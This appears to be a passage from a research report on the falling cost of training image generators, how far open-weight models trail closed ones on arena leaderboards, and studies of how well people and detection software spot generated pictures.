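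The resulting model was mostly a little worse than the models of 2022. Its distance from real photographs was 12.66, against 12.24 for GLIDE, 10.39 for DALL·E 2 and 9.12 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. On GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, it scored 0.46 out of 1, against 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.50 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.52 for DALL·E 2. DALL·E 2's advantage came mostly from prompts that asked for two objects or a particular number of objects.

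These scores miss some of what people would notice. Sehwag and colleagues also trained a version without the synthetic images, and it got the same GenEval score and almost the same distance score. But when they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can compare pictures, to judge the two versions on a large set of prompts, the one trained with synthetic images won 63% of the comparisons and the other won 21%.

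On A100s, the main run would have taken about 1,270 chip-hours, roughly 1/118 of what the first Stable Diffusion needed two years earlier. That is a much faster fall than in image classification, where Pilz and colleagues report that the computing needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, which would be a sixfold fall over two years. The comparison is rough, since the cheap model isn't quite as good as DALL·E 2 and its developers had better ready-made parts to start from.

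### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025), whose weights are public, is one of the few recent strong models with a published training cost. It reports 314,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips for a model with 6 billion parameters, or $628,000 at $2 an hour. Low-resolution training and the broader training that followed made up most of the cost in almost equal shares, and the final polishing cost only $48,000.

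*SeFi-Image* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 5 billion parameters that took 125,000 GPU-hours on A800s, a slower chip. Its developers estimate that this is 10–20% of the computing Z-Image used, and they report comparable or better benchmark results. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would have cost about $250,000, perhaps less because A800s are older. A text-to-image model in *Know, then Draw* (2026) took about 6,600 H100-hours, which would cost about $13,000 at the same rate.

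The cheapest training runs now cost about $50. In *Asuka-FM*, Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 206 million parameters on a single RTX 4090, a gaming card. Training took 149 hours and cost $49.17 at a rental price of 33 cents an hour. They used only 625,000 images and, like Sehwag and colleagues, reduced computation by dropping 75% of the patches in the middle of the network. The model scored 0.609 on GenEval, above DALL·E 2's 0.52, without training on data designed to raise that score.

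| Model | Year | Chip-hours | Training cost | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 2022 | about 1,000,000 (A100, a guess) | about $2.1 million | 0.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 2022 | 150,000 (A100) | $300,000 to $600,000 | 0.43 (version 1.5) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 200,000 (A100) | $300,000 to $800,000 | 0.50 |
| PixArt-α | 2023 | 18,000 (A100 equivalent) | $28,400 | 0.48 |
| Sehwag and colleagues' model | 2024 | 500 (H100) | $1,890 | 0.46 |
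| Z-Image | 2025 | 314,000 (H800) | $628,000 | – |
| SeFi-Image, largest version | 2026 | 125,000 (A800) | about $250,000 | – |
| Asuka-FM | 2026 | 149 (RTX 4090) | $49 | 0.61 |

The last row shows that one person with a gaming card can train a model that follows simple prompts at least as well as DALL·E 2. But $49 may not buy everything DALL·E 2 could do, because GenEval checks whether the requested things are in the picture, and a model can do well on it without making a convincing photograph of a person.

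### More followers, and better leaders

The table shows both trends that Pilz and colleagues describe. Over time, more people can afford the same performance (the access effect), and the same budget buys a better model (the performance effect).

The rows with GenEval scores show the access effect. Reaching a score of around 0.5 cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2022, which a startup could pay, and tens of thousands in 2023, which a university group could pay. By 2024 a determined hobbyist could afford it.

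The first Stable Diffusion and Z-Image illustrate the performance effect. Their developers estimate that each cost around $600,000, but Z-Image is far better at realistic pictures and lettering. The leaders have also been raising their budgets. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 per year, though this covers frontier AI in general and may not hold for image models.

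A leader's advantage is worth less once followers' models are good enough for the task. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits. These passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so there was little to gain from a better program. Faking photographs probably has a similar ceiling. Once viewers can't tell a fake portrait from a real one, a forger gains little from a newer model that can also draw a perfect street map.

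### Can chip restrictions slow image models?

US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China could lengthen a lead by making training harder for Chinese followers, but the evidence from image models is discouraging. Developers trained Z-Image and SeFi-Image on H800 and A800 chips, versions that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules.

On 14 January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu announced GLM-Image, an open model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips rather than Nvidia's, according to Invezz's *China’s Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026). The company called it the first leading Chinese model of its kind to complete training on domestic hardware. GLM-Image was competitive but not the best. *Refining Words in Pictures* reports that it scored 84.78% on DPG-Bench, which tests how well pictures match long descriptions, against 88.32%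 for Alibaba's Qwen-Image and 88.63% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. The chips may have held it back a little, but the data or the design may have too.

The main problem with chip restrictions is that image models need so few chips. A cluster of 256 H800s, the same number of chips used to train the first Stable Diffusion, could complete the 314,000 GPU-hours of training for Z-Image in 51 days. Restrictions designed for clusters of many thousands of chips would have to be far stricter to prevent this, and they would still not cover a model trained on a gaming card.

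### What the headline costs leave out

All these figures cover only the final training run and leave out salaries, data, failed attempts and the ready-made parts that developers took from others. The Decoder suspected in 2022 that staff and data were the main expense.

For companies, this is largely right. Stability AI's bills went far beyond one training run, and by October 2023 its computing costs had helped to reduce its reserves to $4 million, according to a news summary posted by the bot AutoTL;DR. The summary is weak evidence for the exact sum, but it fits the general pattern, in which a firm has to keep paying for researchers, experiments and computers to stay near the frontier. An amateur who only wants to match an old model can follow a published recipe and do the work in their spare time. The recipes are also getting easier. *MiniDog* (2026) is teaching material for university students,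 who can use four gaming cards to train, in about an hour, a small model that draws dog breeds.

Failed runs seem to add less to the cost than one might expect, at least for small projects. Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's image model in *HobbyLM* (2026) cost about $300 for the main training and about $445 with all the experiments. A team inventing a new method would spend more on failed runs. But even if trial and error multiplied the cost of the $1,890 run by ten, the total would be $18,900, which is less than the price of a typical new car.

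Data matters more for the best models than for weaker ones. Z-Image used large internal collections and SeFi-Image used 450 million internal images, which a newcomer would find hard to match. PixArt-α also relied on 10 million private images. However, Sehwag and colleagues deliberately used only public datasets and still got close to the quality of 2022 models.

The objection is strongest when applied to borrowed parts, because none of the cheap projects trained everything from scratch. Sehwag and colleagues took their autoencoder from a later version of Stable Diffusion and their text encoder from the CLIP family, and another model generated many of their captions. Rodrigo González and colleagues took their autoencoder from FLUX.2, a much larger image generator, and their text encoder from a language model.

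Some of these parts would be cheap to replace. Chen and colleagues tried training an autoencoder, which took 25 hours on 64 chips, and writing the captions took another 24 hours. Adding both would have raised their computing bill by about 8%. They gave no such estimate for the text encoder, which has 4.3 billion parameters, or for LLaVA. Running the borrowed parts can also be expensive. Mosaic spent $7,600 passing its training data through them, on top of its main estimate.

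A follower can download all these parts for free, so their original cost is no obstacle. But we can't infer from the low prices what a small group could do if nobody shared anything.

If developers had kept publishing parts and papers after April 2022, but nobody had released a complete image generator, several companies could still have afforded to train one straight away. An individual with a few thousand dollars would have had to wait until about 2024, when Sehwag and colleagues published their method. That is a lead time of more than two years, instead of the 138 days Stable Diffusion took to appear. The wait might have been even longer, because Sehwag and colleagues trained their model partly on millions of pictures from other people's generators. On this estimate, releasing weights shortened an individual's wait by at least a year and a half.

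### Running and adapting a finished model

Running a model costs very little. In 2022, Stable Diffusion's project notes, copied on GitLink, listed a minimum of 10 gigabytes of graphics card memory, though The Decoder put the minimum at 5.1 gigabytes. Stability AI's launch announcement said the model could generate a 512 by 512 pixel image in a few seconds.

The faster version of Z-Image is about seven times larger than Stable Diffusion but fits on a home graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It needs only 8 denoising steps per picture, compared with the 50 typically used for Stable Diffusion, which offsets part of the slowdown from its size. Its developers report times of under a second on an H800, but a home card will take longer. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports 1.75 seconds per image for two other models on an A100, which at $2 an hour is about a tenth of a cent. Even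 if a picture took a minute on a rented RTX 4090, it would cost about half a cent.

That makes running a model at home cheaper than most hosted services. In 2022 Stability AI charged about $12 for 1,000 prompts on its website, or 1.2 cents each. GLM-Image's developers charge 0.1 yuan, or about 1.5 cents, according to TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China’s First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026). Someone who makes a few hundred pictures would hardly notice the difference, so a malicious user would run a model at home mainly because nobody filters the requests.

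Fine-tuning a model costs more than making pictures with it but far less than training one from scratch. In *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026), specialising the large open-weight model FLUX.1-dev in one type of picture took an estimated 14 to 21 hours on a single workstation card. At $2 an hour, that would cost $28 to $42. The card had 96 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming card, but smaller models need less. Chen and colleagues taught PixArt-α to draw a particular object from a few photographs in 300 training steps, compared with several hundred thousand for the model's original training.

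Alibaba has already paid the $628,000 for Z-Image, and anyone can download the result, so a malicious user only has to pay to run the model and perhaps fine-tune it. Generating a thousand pictures on a rented gaming card would cost at most about $5.50, even at a minute each, and fine-tuning might add $40. Someone who already owns a suitable card would pay only for electricity.

The falling price of training affects this person indirectly, because more developers might publish a capable model. When training a good model cost millions of dollars, a handful of companies could in theory have agreed to keep theirs private. If training costs a few thousand dollars, such an agreement would have to include university groups, small startups and hobbyists, many of whom routinely publish their weights.

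## Rating studies: how far open models trail closed ones

Anyone could download Stable Diffusion 138 days after OpenAI demonstrated DALL·E 2, and the cost of training a similar model then fell quickly. Neither fact shows whether the later models' pictures were as good, so researchers have asked people to score pictures from different models, and public websites have collected millions of votes on which of two pictures is better.

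### When followers matched DALL·E 2

In 2022, DALL·E 2 was still better than Stable Diffusion, especially at faces. For *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark*, Petsiuk, Siemenn and colleagues (2022) asked 20 computer science graduate students to rate pictures from both models from 1 to 5. The three tasks were to generate a particular number of objects, objects with particular shapes, and photorealistic faces. Each task had ten prompts at each of three levels of difficulty. The researchers converted the resulting 3,600 ratings to percentages.

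| Task | DALL·E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 65.7% | 54.4% |
| Faces | 81.7% | 70.2% |
| Shapes | 56.8% | 57.6% |

On easy prompts for faces, which described one person by one or two features, DALL·E 2 scored 93.5% and Stable Diffusion 72.5%. On medium prompts the models were almost level, at 74.3% and 74.0%, probably because OpenAI's filters lowered DALL·E 2's score. DALL·E 2 got 20%, the lowest possible score, on one medium prompt, and Petsiuk and colleagues note that the filters blocked a request in this task. Without that prompt, DALL·E 2 leads 80% to 72%.

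In a larger study, *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) compared 26 models that they could access by July 2023. At least five people scored each picture from 1 to 5 on whether it looked like a real photograph. The closed model DALL·E 2 ranked first. An open model, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, ranked second. It is a version of Stable Diffusion that the developer Dreamlike.art fine-tuned on photographs. Stable Diffusion 1.4, without that fine-tuning, beat 22 of the other 25 models. These results give the order of the models but not the margins between them.

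The open models were further behind on complicated instructions. On prompts that tested counting, positions and relations between objects, DALL·E 2 beat 99% of the other models on average, while Dreamlike Photoreal beat 53%.

Even a model that matched DALL·E 2 did not make convincing photographs. No model averaged more than 3 out of 5 for photorealism, while real photographs averaged 4.48.

The 26 models include DeepFloyd IF, an open imitation of Imagen, but not Imagen itself. DeepFloyd IF's largest version beat only 14 of the 25 others on photorealism and lost to DALL·E 2, whereas Saharia and colleagues' raters had preferred Imagen to DALL·E 2. So DeepFloyd IF was probably not as good as Imagen.

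Lee and colleagues also give a reason to distrust claims of parity based on automated scores. The usual automated measure, distance from real photographs, correlated at only 0.59 with people's ratings of photorealism, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored better than DALL·E 2 on that measure, but people found DALL·E 2's pictures more realistic.

### How arena ratings work

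A study with a fixed list of models goes out of date within months. Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, and the testing company Artificial Analysis run continuous contests instead. A visitor sees two pictures that unnamed models made from the same prompt, and picks the better one. A program then gives every model a rating, choosing the numbers so that the gaps between them fit the votes. If one model is *d* points above another, its expected share of the votes between them is

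*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 100 gives 64%, a gap of 200 gives 76% and a gap of 400 gives 91%.

Written as odds, the same formula is *p*/(1 − *p*) = 10^(*d*/400), so adding rating gaps multiplies the odds. If voters prefer model A to model B by two to one, and B to C by two to one, the formula predicts that they would prefer A to C by four to one, even if nobody has compared A with C. This lets us compare a model from 2026 with DALL·E 2, although the estimate gets less reliable as the chain of comparisons gets longer.

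On 19 January, Arena (2026) rated the leading model, from OpenAI, at 1238 and the best downloadable one, from the Chinese company Tencent, at 1150. The gap is 88 points, so

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.22)) ≈ 0.62

Voters would prefer OpenAI's picture to Tencent's about 62 times in 100. Using Tencent's model is only a small disadvantage for someone who can make ten pictures and keep the best.

Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions the same. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was rated 1339 in June 2026 but 1171 by late September, apparently because Artificial Analysis had changed the scale to put one open model, FLUX.2 [dev], at exactly 1000. Ratings from different sites or dates are therefore not comparable. Arena's November report that the best open model has "86% of the frontier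 score" also means little, because the percentage would change if the same number of points were added to every rating.

### The lag in months

The September version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rates 165 models on a single scale, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 455 points to OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at 1195. DALL·E 2 is rated 542, plus or minus 11. At these ratings, it would beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 62% of votes, about the same advantage as OpenAI's leading model had over Tencent's in January 2026.

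Stable Diffusion 2.1, from December 2022, has 548 points, which makes it level with DALL·E 2. Stable Diffusion XL, from July 2023, has 677 and would win 69% of the votes against DALL·E 2. The lead over a person with a home computer was therefore four and a half months if a roughly comparable model is enough, eight months if voters must like it equally, and fifteen months if they must clearly prefer it. (Lee and colleagues' raters would put the second date later, since they still ranked DALL·E 2 above Stable Diffusion 2.1.)

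The next table repeats the calculation for later models. Each closed model in it had the highest rating of any model out by its release date. Its match is the first open-weight model with an equal or higher rating.

| Closed leader | Rating | Released | First open match | Rating | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 (OpenAI) | 542 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 548 | December 2022 | 8 months |
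| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 776 | September 2023 | Playground v2.5 | 776 | February 2024 | 5 months |
| Midjourney v6 | 874 | December 2023 | Infinity 8B | 874 | February 2025 | 14 months |
| Imagen 3, second version (Google) | 915 | December 2024 | HunyuanImage 3.0 | 944 | September 2025 | 9 months |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 1010 | April 2025 | Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | 1011 | June 2026 | 14 months |
| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | 1028 | September 2025 | Qwen-Image-2.1 | 1035 | September 2026 | 12 months |
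| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 1100 | November 2025 | None by late September 2026 | – | – | Over 10 months |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 1171 | April 2026 | None by late September 2026 | – | – | Over 5 months |

The completed lags run from 5 to 14 months, with no obvious trend. The two unfinished ones can only get longer, so an average of the completed lags would be too low.

An open model took either five months or between ten and eleven to catch DALL·E 3, depending on how clear the match has to be. The shorter figure is for Playground v2.5, which has exactly the same rating as DALL·E 3. The longer one is for FLUX.1 [dev], the first open model to beat it decisively, released in August 2024 by Black Forest Labs, which several of the people behind Stable Diffusion founded. Artificial Analysis gives FLUX.1 [dev] 841 points, enough for 59% of the votes against DALL·E 3, but Arena's voters put those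 two models about level.

The two sites disagree much more about GPT Image 1, the model behind the image generation that OpenAI added to GPT-4o and ChatGPT in spring 2025. Tencent published the weights of HunyuanImage 3.0 that September. Pandaily's *Tencent Hunyuan Image 3.0* (2025) reported that the model took first place on Arena's board on 5 October, ahead of Google's Nano Banana. This means that Arena's voters ranked an open model above everything OpenAI and Google offered within about five months of GPT Image 1's release. HunyuanImage 3.0 is still 66 points behind GPT Image 1 on Artificial Analysis, where no open model caught up for 14 months.

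Small differences in rating can also add many months to a lag. FLUX.2 [dev], an open model from November 2025, is rated only 10 points below OpenAI's GPT Image 1, so voters would choose GPT Image 1's picture 51% of the time. Few users would notice such a small difference, and counting FLUX.2 [dev] as a match would cut the lag from 14 months to seven.

Part of the lag comes from developers keeping their better models private, so a long lag doesn't show that followers can't build better ones. Seven companies offer hosted models that Artificial Analysis rates above Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open model. One of them is Alibaba, which also made Qwen-Image-2.1. Its hosted Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro came out two months before Qwen-Image-2.1 and has 1088 points. If Alibaba released the weights of Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, the gap between the leader and the best open model would shrink from 160 points to 107.

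### GPT Image 2 and its successors

The largest lead on record came in April 2026, though early voting inflated it. On 21 April, Arena (2026) announced that GPT Image 2 had entered its leaderboard at 1512 points, 242 ahead of the next best model. A gap of that size implies that GPT Image 2 would win 80% of votes between the two. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) called the gap the largest in the leaderboard's history and attributed it to the way the model plans the layout and checks the spelling of any text before it draws.

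Two weeks later, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) recorded a revised score for GPT Image 2 that reflected votes from the site's full user base. By 10 August, Arena scored Microsoft's new MAI-Image-2.6 at 1336, 45 points behind GPT Image 2. That implies a score of 1381 for OpenAI's model, down 131 points since April. If its April rivals' scores had not changed, its lead over them would have fallen from 242 points to 111, and its share of votes against them from 80% to 65%.

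Something similar seems to have happened the winter before. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) ranked an OpenAI model first on 16 December, with a rating of 1264 after 8,871 votes. A month and some 37,000 votes later, OpenAI's highest-rated model was at 1238. First-week ratings are therefore a poor basis for judging how far ahead a lab is.

OpenAI released GPT Image 2.5 on 8 September 2026 in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, judged Sunburst the stronger. By 29 November, Arena (2026) ranked GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first for art prompts with 1422 points, followed by the newer GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst with 1418. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 scored 1376, level with the original GPT Image 2, so OpenAI's closest closed rival took about seven months to match that model. The best open model was still Qwen-Image-2.1, with 86% of the top score, or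 about 1223 points, some 150 behind GPT Image 2.

The boards show these gaps between the leader and the best open model. The two rows for 9 April come from separate Arena boards, one for photorealistic prompts (Arena, 2026) and one for prompts for pictures containing text (Arena, 2026).

| Date | Board | Leader | Best open model | Gap | Leader's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | LMArena, all prompts | 1264 | 1152 | 112 | 66% |
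| 19 January 2026 | Arena, all prompts | 1238 | 1150 | 88 | 62% |
| 9 April 2026 | Arena, photorealistic | 1266 | 1152 | 114 | 66% |
| 9 April 2026 | Arena, text | 1292 | 1161 | 131 | 68% |
| Late September 2026 | Artificial Analysis, all prompts | 1195 | 1035 | 160 | 72% |
| 29 November 2026 | Arena, art | 1422 | about 1223 | about 199 | 76% |

The gap appears to have grown during 2026, though the rows cover different prompts and two sets of voters. Large gaps have occurred before. On Artificial Analysis' September scale, Midjourney v6 was 197 points ahead of the best open model when it came out in December 2023. By August 2024 the gap had fallen to 49 points, because Black Forest Labs released its best model, FLUX.1 [pro], as a hosted service and the slightly weaker FLUX.1 [dev] as a download in the same month. The gap was back up to 136 points in April 2025, when GPT Image 1 came out.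 It jumps when a lab makes an advance and shrinks when someone releases a strong open model, so one month's gap is a poor guide to the next month's.

### Are image models unusual?

Epoch AI has measured the same kind of lag for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, using a capability index that combines many benchmark results. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The open models were four months behind on average, or six months under a stricter rule that the open model's estimated score must be higher than the old leader's. An earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025 found a lag of three months.

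The image ratings allow a rough version of this calculation for the same five months. FLUX.2 [dev] was the best open model throughout, with 1000 points on Artificial Analysis' scale. The leading model was last rated below that just before GPT Image 1 came out in April 2025. The lag therefore grew from between eight and nine months in January to over thirteen in late May, and averaged about eleven, almost twice Epoch AI's figure under the stricter rule.

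Arena's votes give a much shorter lag. HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked first in October 2025, and the models clearly ahead of it in December seem to date from November or later. If we count from mid-November, the lag over the same five months averages about four months, the same as Epoch AI's main estimate. Image models may therefore lag no more than general ones, or considerably more, depending on which set of votes is more reliable.

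Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public tests. Leading labs also hold back some of their most capable models. Unreleased models are a problem for image ratings too, since a leaderboard can only rate what a developer submits or sells.

### What voters reward

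Arena votes measure which picture people prefer, and people can prefer a picture for many reasons besides realism. Lee and colleagues found that Openjourney, an open model fine-tuned on Midjourney's pictures, beat 84% of the other models on measures of beauty but only 8% on photorealism. A model can therefore rise in an arena's rankings by making prettier pictures without becoming more useful to a forger.

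Legible text also counts for a lot in the ratings. MAI-Image-2.6 scored 79 points higher than its predecessor overall and 91 points higher for text rendering, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). In April, closed models also led open ones by more on text than on photorealistic prompts. Good lettering helps with a fake document or a poster but hardly matters for a fake portrait.

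When Arena split its leaderboard into seven categories, it gave the example of Alibaba's open model Qwen-Image-2512, which in late January 2026 ranked 13th overall but 6th for portraits. The overall lag therefore probably overstates how far this model trailed closed models at pictures of people. Another open model, FLUX.2 [dev], did worse on portraits than its overall standing would suggest.

The operators' choices also affect the size of the gaps. Arena removed about 15% of prompts as unsuitable, such as requests for a written CV or a video. This raised the ratings of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, because votes on meaningless prompts had been close to random. The cleaned ratings are surely better, but some of the difference between gaps measured before and after the change may come from the cleaning.

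A rating also depends on how the model is run. Artificial Analysis rates HunyuanImage 3.0 at 944, but rates the version on Tencent's own cloud at 985. Tencent may be rewriting prompts or using better settings, which someone who downloads the weights would have to work out alone. But that person can also fine-tune the model for one purpose, as Dreamlike.art did with Stable Diffusion. The leaderboards mostly rate general versions, so the ratings may understate how good a specialised open model is at a narrow task, such as producing realistic photographs of people.

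Filters can make a closed model score lower than its image-generation ability warrants, as the blocked prompt in Petsiuk and colleagues' test shows. Such a refusal is a measurement error when estimating how capable the leader is.

Open models have moved far past DALL·E 2, and none of these problems is large enough to cast doubt on that. By the formula, FLUX.1 [dev] would win 85% of votes against DALL·E 2, and Qwen-Image-2.1 would win 94%. Even the faster version of Z-Image, which fits on a home graphics card and is 254 points behind GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, would win 91%.

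## Experiments on detecting generated images and filtering training data

Arena's voters know that both pictures are generated, so their votes don't show how often either would pass for a photograph. Researchers test that by mixing generated pictures with real ones and asking people, or software, to tell them apart. The results also help show how useful a lead is for preparedness, because institutions could use the time to train the public to spot generated pictures or to build a detector. Developers could use it to filter their training data, so that a model they later publish is worse at making harmful pictures.

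### How often people spot a generated picture

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Its 50,444 participants judged pictures from a set of 149 real photographs and 450 images made with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe's Firefly. Excluding pictures that more than 90% of people got right, participants correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the real ones. They caught 72% of the generated pictures when they had one second to look and 82% when they had twenty.

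Accuracy in other recent studies ranges from barely better than guessing to quite good. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), 12,500 players of a Microsoft online quiz made 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. The 165 people tested in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) were right 54% of the time. But the 1,664 people who judged portraits in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) averaged 85.2%. An older study, *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), found 61.3%, so there is no obvious decline in accuracy as generators have improved.

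The choice of pictures probably explains much of the spread in accuracy. Pavão deliberately chose difficult ones. In Kim and Kim's pool, two thirds of the portraits were generated, so if the program drew evenly from it, someone who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67%. Kamali and colleagues measured the effect of selection by generating 482 new pictures from the prompts behind 39 of their originals. The 39 they had selected were more convincing than 84% of the new ones. A careful forger can be just as selective, so the lower accuracy figures are probably a better guide to how well people detect deliberate fakes.

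Accuracy also varies widely between viewers, which averages don't show. Among phone users in Kim and Kim's study, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or about 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65.

### Do open models deceive as well as closed ones?

If open models fool people as often as closed ones, a leading lab's advantage in quality protects nobody from forgeries. To compare them, we need to allow for people who are simply suspicious, since someone who calls every picture fake will catch every fake. A simple correction is

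*J* = *h* − *f*

where *h* is the share of generated pictures that people call generated and *f* is the share of real photographs that they call generated. A *J* of 100 points means perfect discrimination, and 0 means that people can't tell the difference. A negative *J* means that the generated pictures look more real than the photographs.

In *OpenFake*, Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to each judge 12 real photographs and 12 generated pictures, two from each of six models. Participants wrongly judged 28% of the real photographs to be generated. The last column subtracts that 28%.

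| Model | Weights | Called generated | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | Closed | 49% | 21 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | Closed | 68% | 40 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] (Black Forest Labs) | Open | 69% | 41 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Stability AI) | Open | 71% | 43 |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | Closed | 81% | 53 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (Stability AI) | Open | 88% | 60 |

FLUX.1 [dev] fooled people about as often as GPT Image 1, which came out eight months later. On Artificial Analysis' scale, GPT Image 1 is 169 points ahead and would win 73% of votes between the two. That large gap in preference doesn't show up as a gap in deception. (With 200 judgments per model, each percentage has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a small difference could still exist.)

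Livernoche and colleagues conclude that images from open models remain relatively easy to spot, but this is mainly true of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which dates from 2022. Images from the two newer open models were harder to spot than Grok 2's. The researchers also equate the result for Imagen 3 with random guessing, although people judged its pictures to be generated much more often than they did real photographs. Imagen 3 has a clear lead in this test, but Kim and Kim's participants found its portraits easier to spot than ChatGPT-4o's, so its lead may depend on what the pictures show.

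An open model did even better in a test without people in the pictures. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, showed 104 people 25 real photographs of landscapes, buildings and interiors, along with five pictures from each of five open models. Participants called 41% of the real photographs generated, but 29% of the pictures from FLUX.1 [dev], which gives a *J* of −12. For Kolors, another open model, they were right 87% of the time. Five hand-picked pictures per model are too few to rank the models, and the real photographs came from stock-photo sites, whose polished style may have looked artificial. Still, the experiment shows that someone with downloaded weights can make scenes that people judge to be real more often than they do some real photographs.

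Even the models of 2022 could sometimes deceive people. Högemann and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 260 participants recognised only 52.6% of a small set of pictures from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. Lee and colleagues' raters, however, gave every model low marks for photorealism. The results are compatible because a model whose average picture is unconvincing may still produce some convincing ones.

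Closed models are most likely to keep an advantage in faces. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found overly smooth skin in more than half of the faces they made with Stable Diffusion 3.5, but in at most a fifth of those from OpenAI's GPT-5 interface. But in Kamali and colleagues' experiment, detection accuracy for portraits was 76% for Midjourney, 74% for Stable Diffusion and 73% for Firefly, so the open model did about as well as the two closed ones. A quality lead seems to offer little protection for these earlier models, but none of the studies includes GPT Image 2 or the best open models of 2026.

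### Training people to look

Brief training in what to look for makes people somewhat better at telling generated images from real ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 intelligence analysts 30 minutes of training, and their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from analysts trusting real photographs more, and their accuracy on those rose by 14.2 points.

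Guo and colleagues trained members of a larger group of 524 people to spot generated faces. Accuracy improved on faces from most of the models tested, and it had not fallen significantly when 342 of the participants took another test five months later. Lessons about a particular model's flaws usually worked better than general advice. Teachers would therefore benefit from early access to a new model, but their lessons might not carry over to a follower's model with different flaws. Training a few hundred fact-checkers within a five-month lead looks feasible, but reaching everyone who might see a fake is a much larger job.

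### Why detection software fails on new generators

A software detector is usually a neural network trained on a pile of real photographs and a pile of generated ones. For each picture it outputs a probability *p* that the picture is generated. Training reduces the average of

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 for a generated picture and 0 for a real one. The penalty is small when *p* is close to the right answer and grows very large when the network is confidently wrong. After training, the user picks a threshold, often 0.5, and treats any picture above it as generated.

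This objective rewards any difference that separates real pictures from generated ones. The easiest difference to learn may be a faint, regular pattern that one generator's decoder leaves in the pixels. A generator with a different decoder leaves a pattern the detector hasn't been trained on, or none, so the detector classifies its pictures as real. Training on more pictures from the same source doesn't necessarily help. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Detectors Fail* that a key problem is that the training data covers little of the possible variation in generated pictures.

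*SciFigDetect*, a 2026 study of generated scientific figures, shows that a detector's score can drop steeply on images from a generator it wasn't trained on. After training on figures from Google's Nano Banana, a detector called Effort scored 97.6% on that generator's figures but only 28.4% on figures from a GPT model. Training on both kinds raised the average to 95.6%, but only for generators the detector had seen.

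Detectors built on CLIP tend to work better across different generators. In *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), three detectors that use convolutional networks, an older design, scored 61–62% across a range of generators, while a CLIP-based one scored about 87%. CLIP's training on captions probably makes its features depend less on the traces left by any one generator.

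Images from recent generators are still difficult to detect. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares detectors on 33 generators. The table shows selected results for two detectors, B-Free and FOX. The retrained B-Free and FOX were not trained on images from any of these generators.

| Generator | Weights | B-Free, off the shelf | B-Free, retrained | FOX |
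|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | Open | 99.0% | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| Midjourney v5 | Closed | 98.5% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Open | 78.2% | 83.3% | 84.1% |
| Z-Image | Open | 75.6% | 70.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | Closed | 60.2% | 63.2% | 72.9% |
| GPT Image 2 | Closed | 72.1% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

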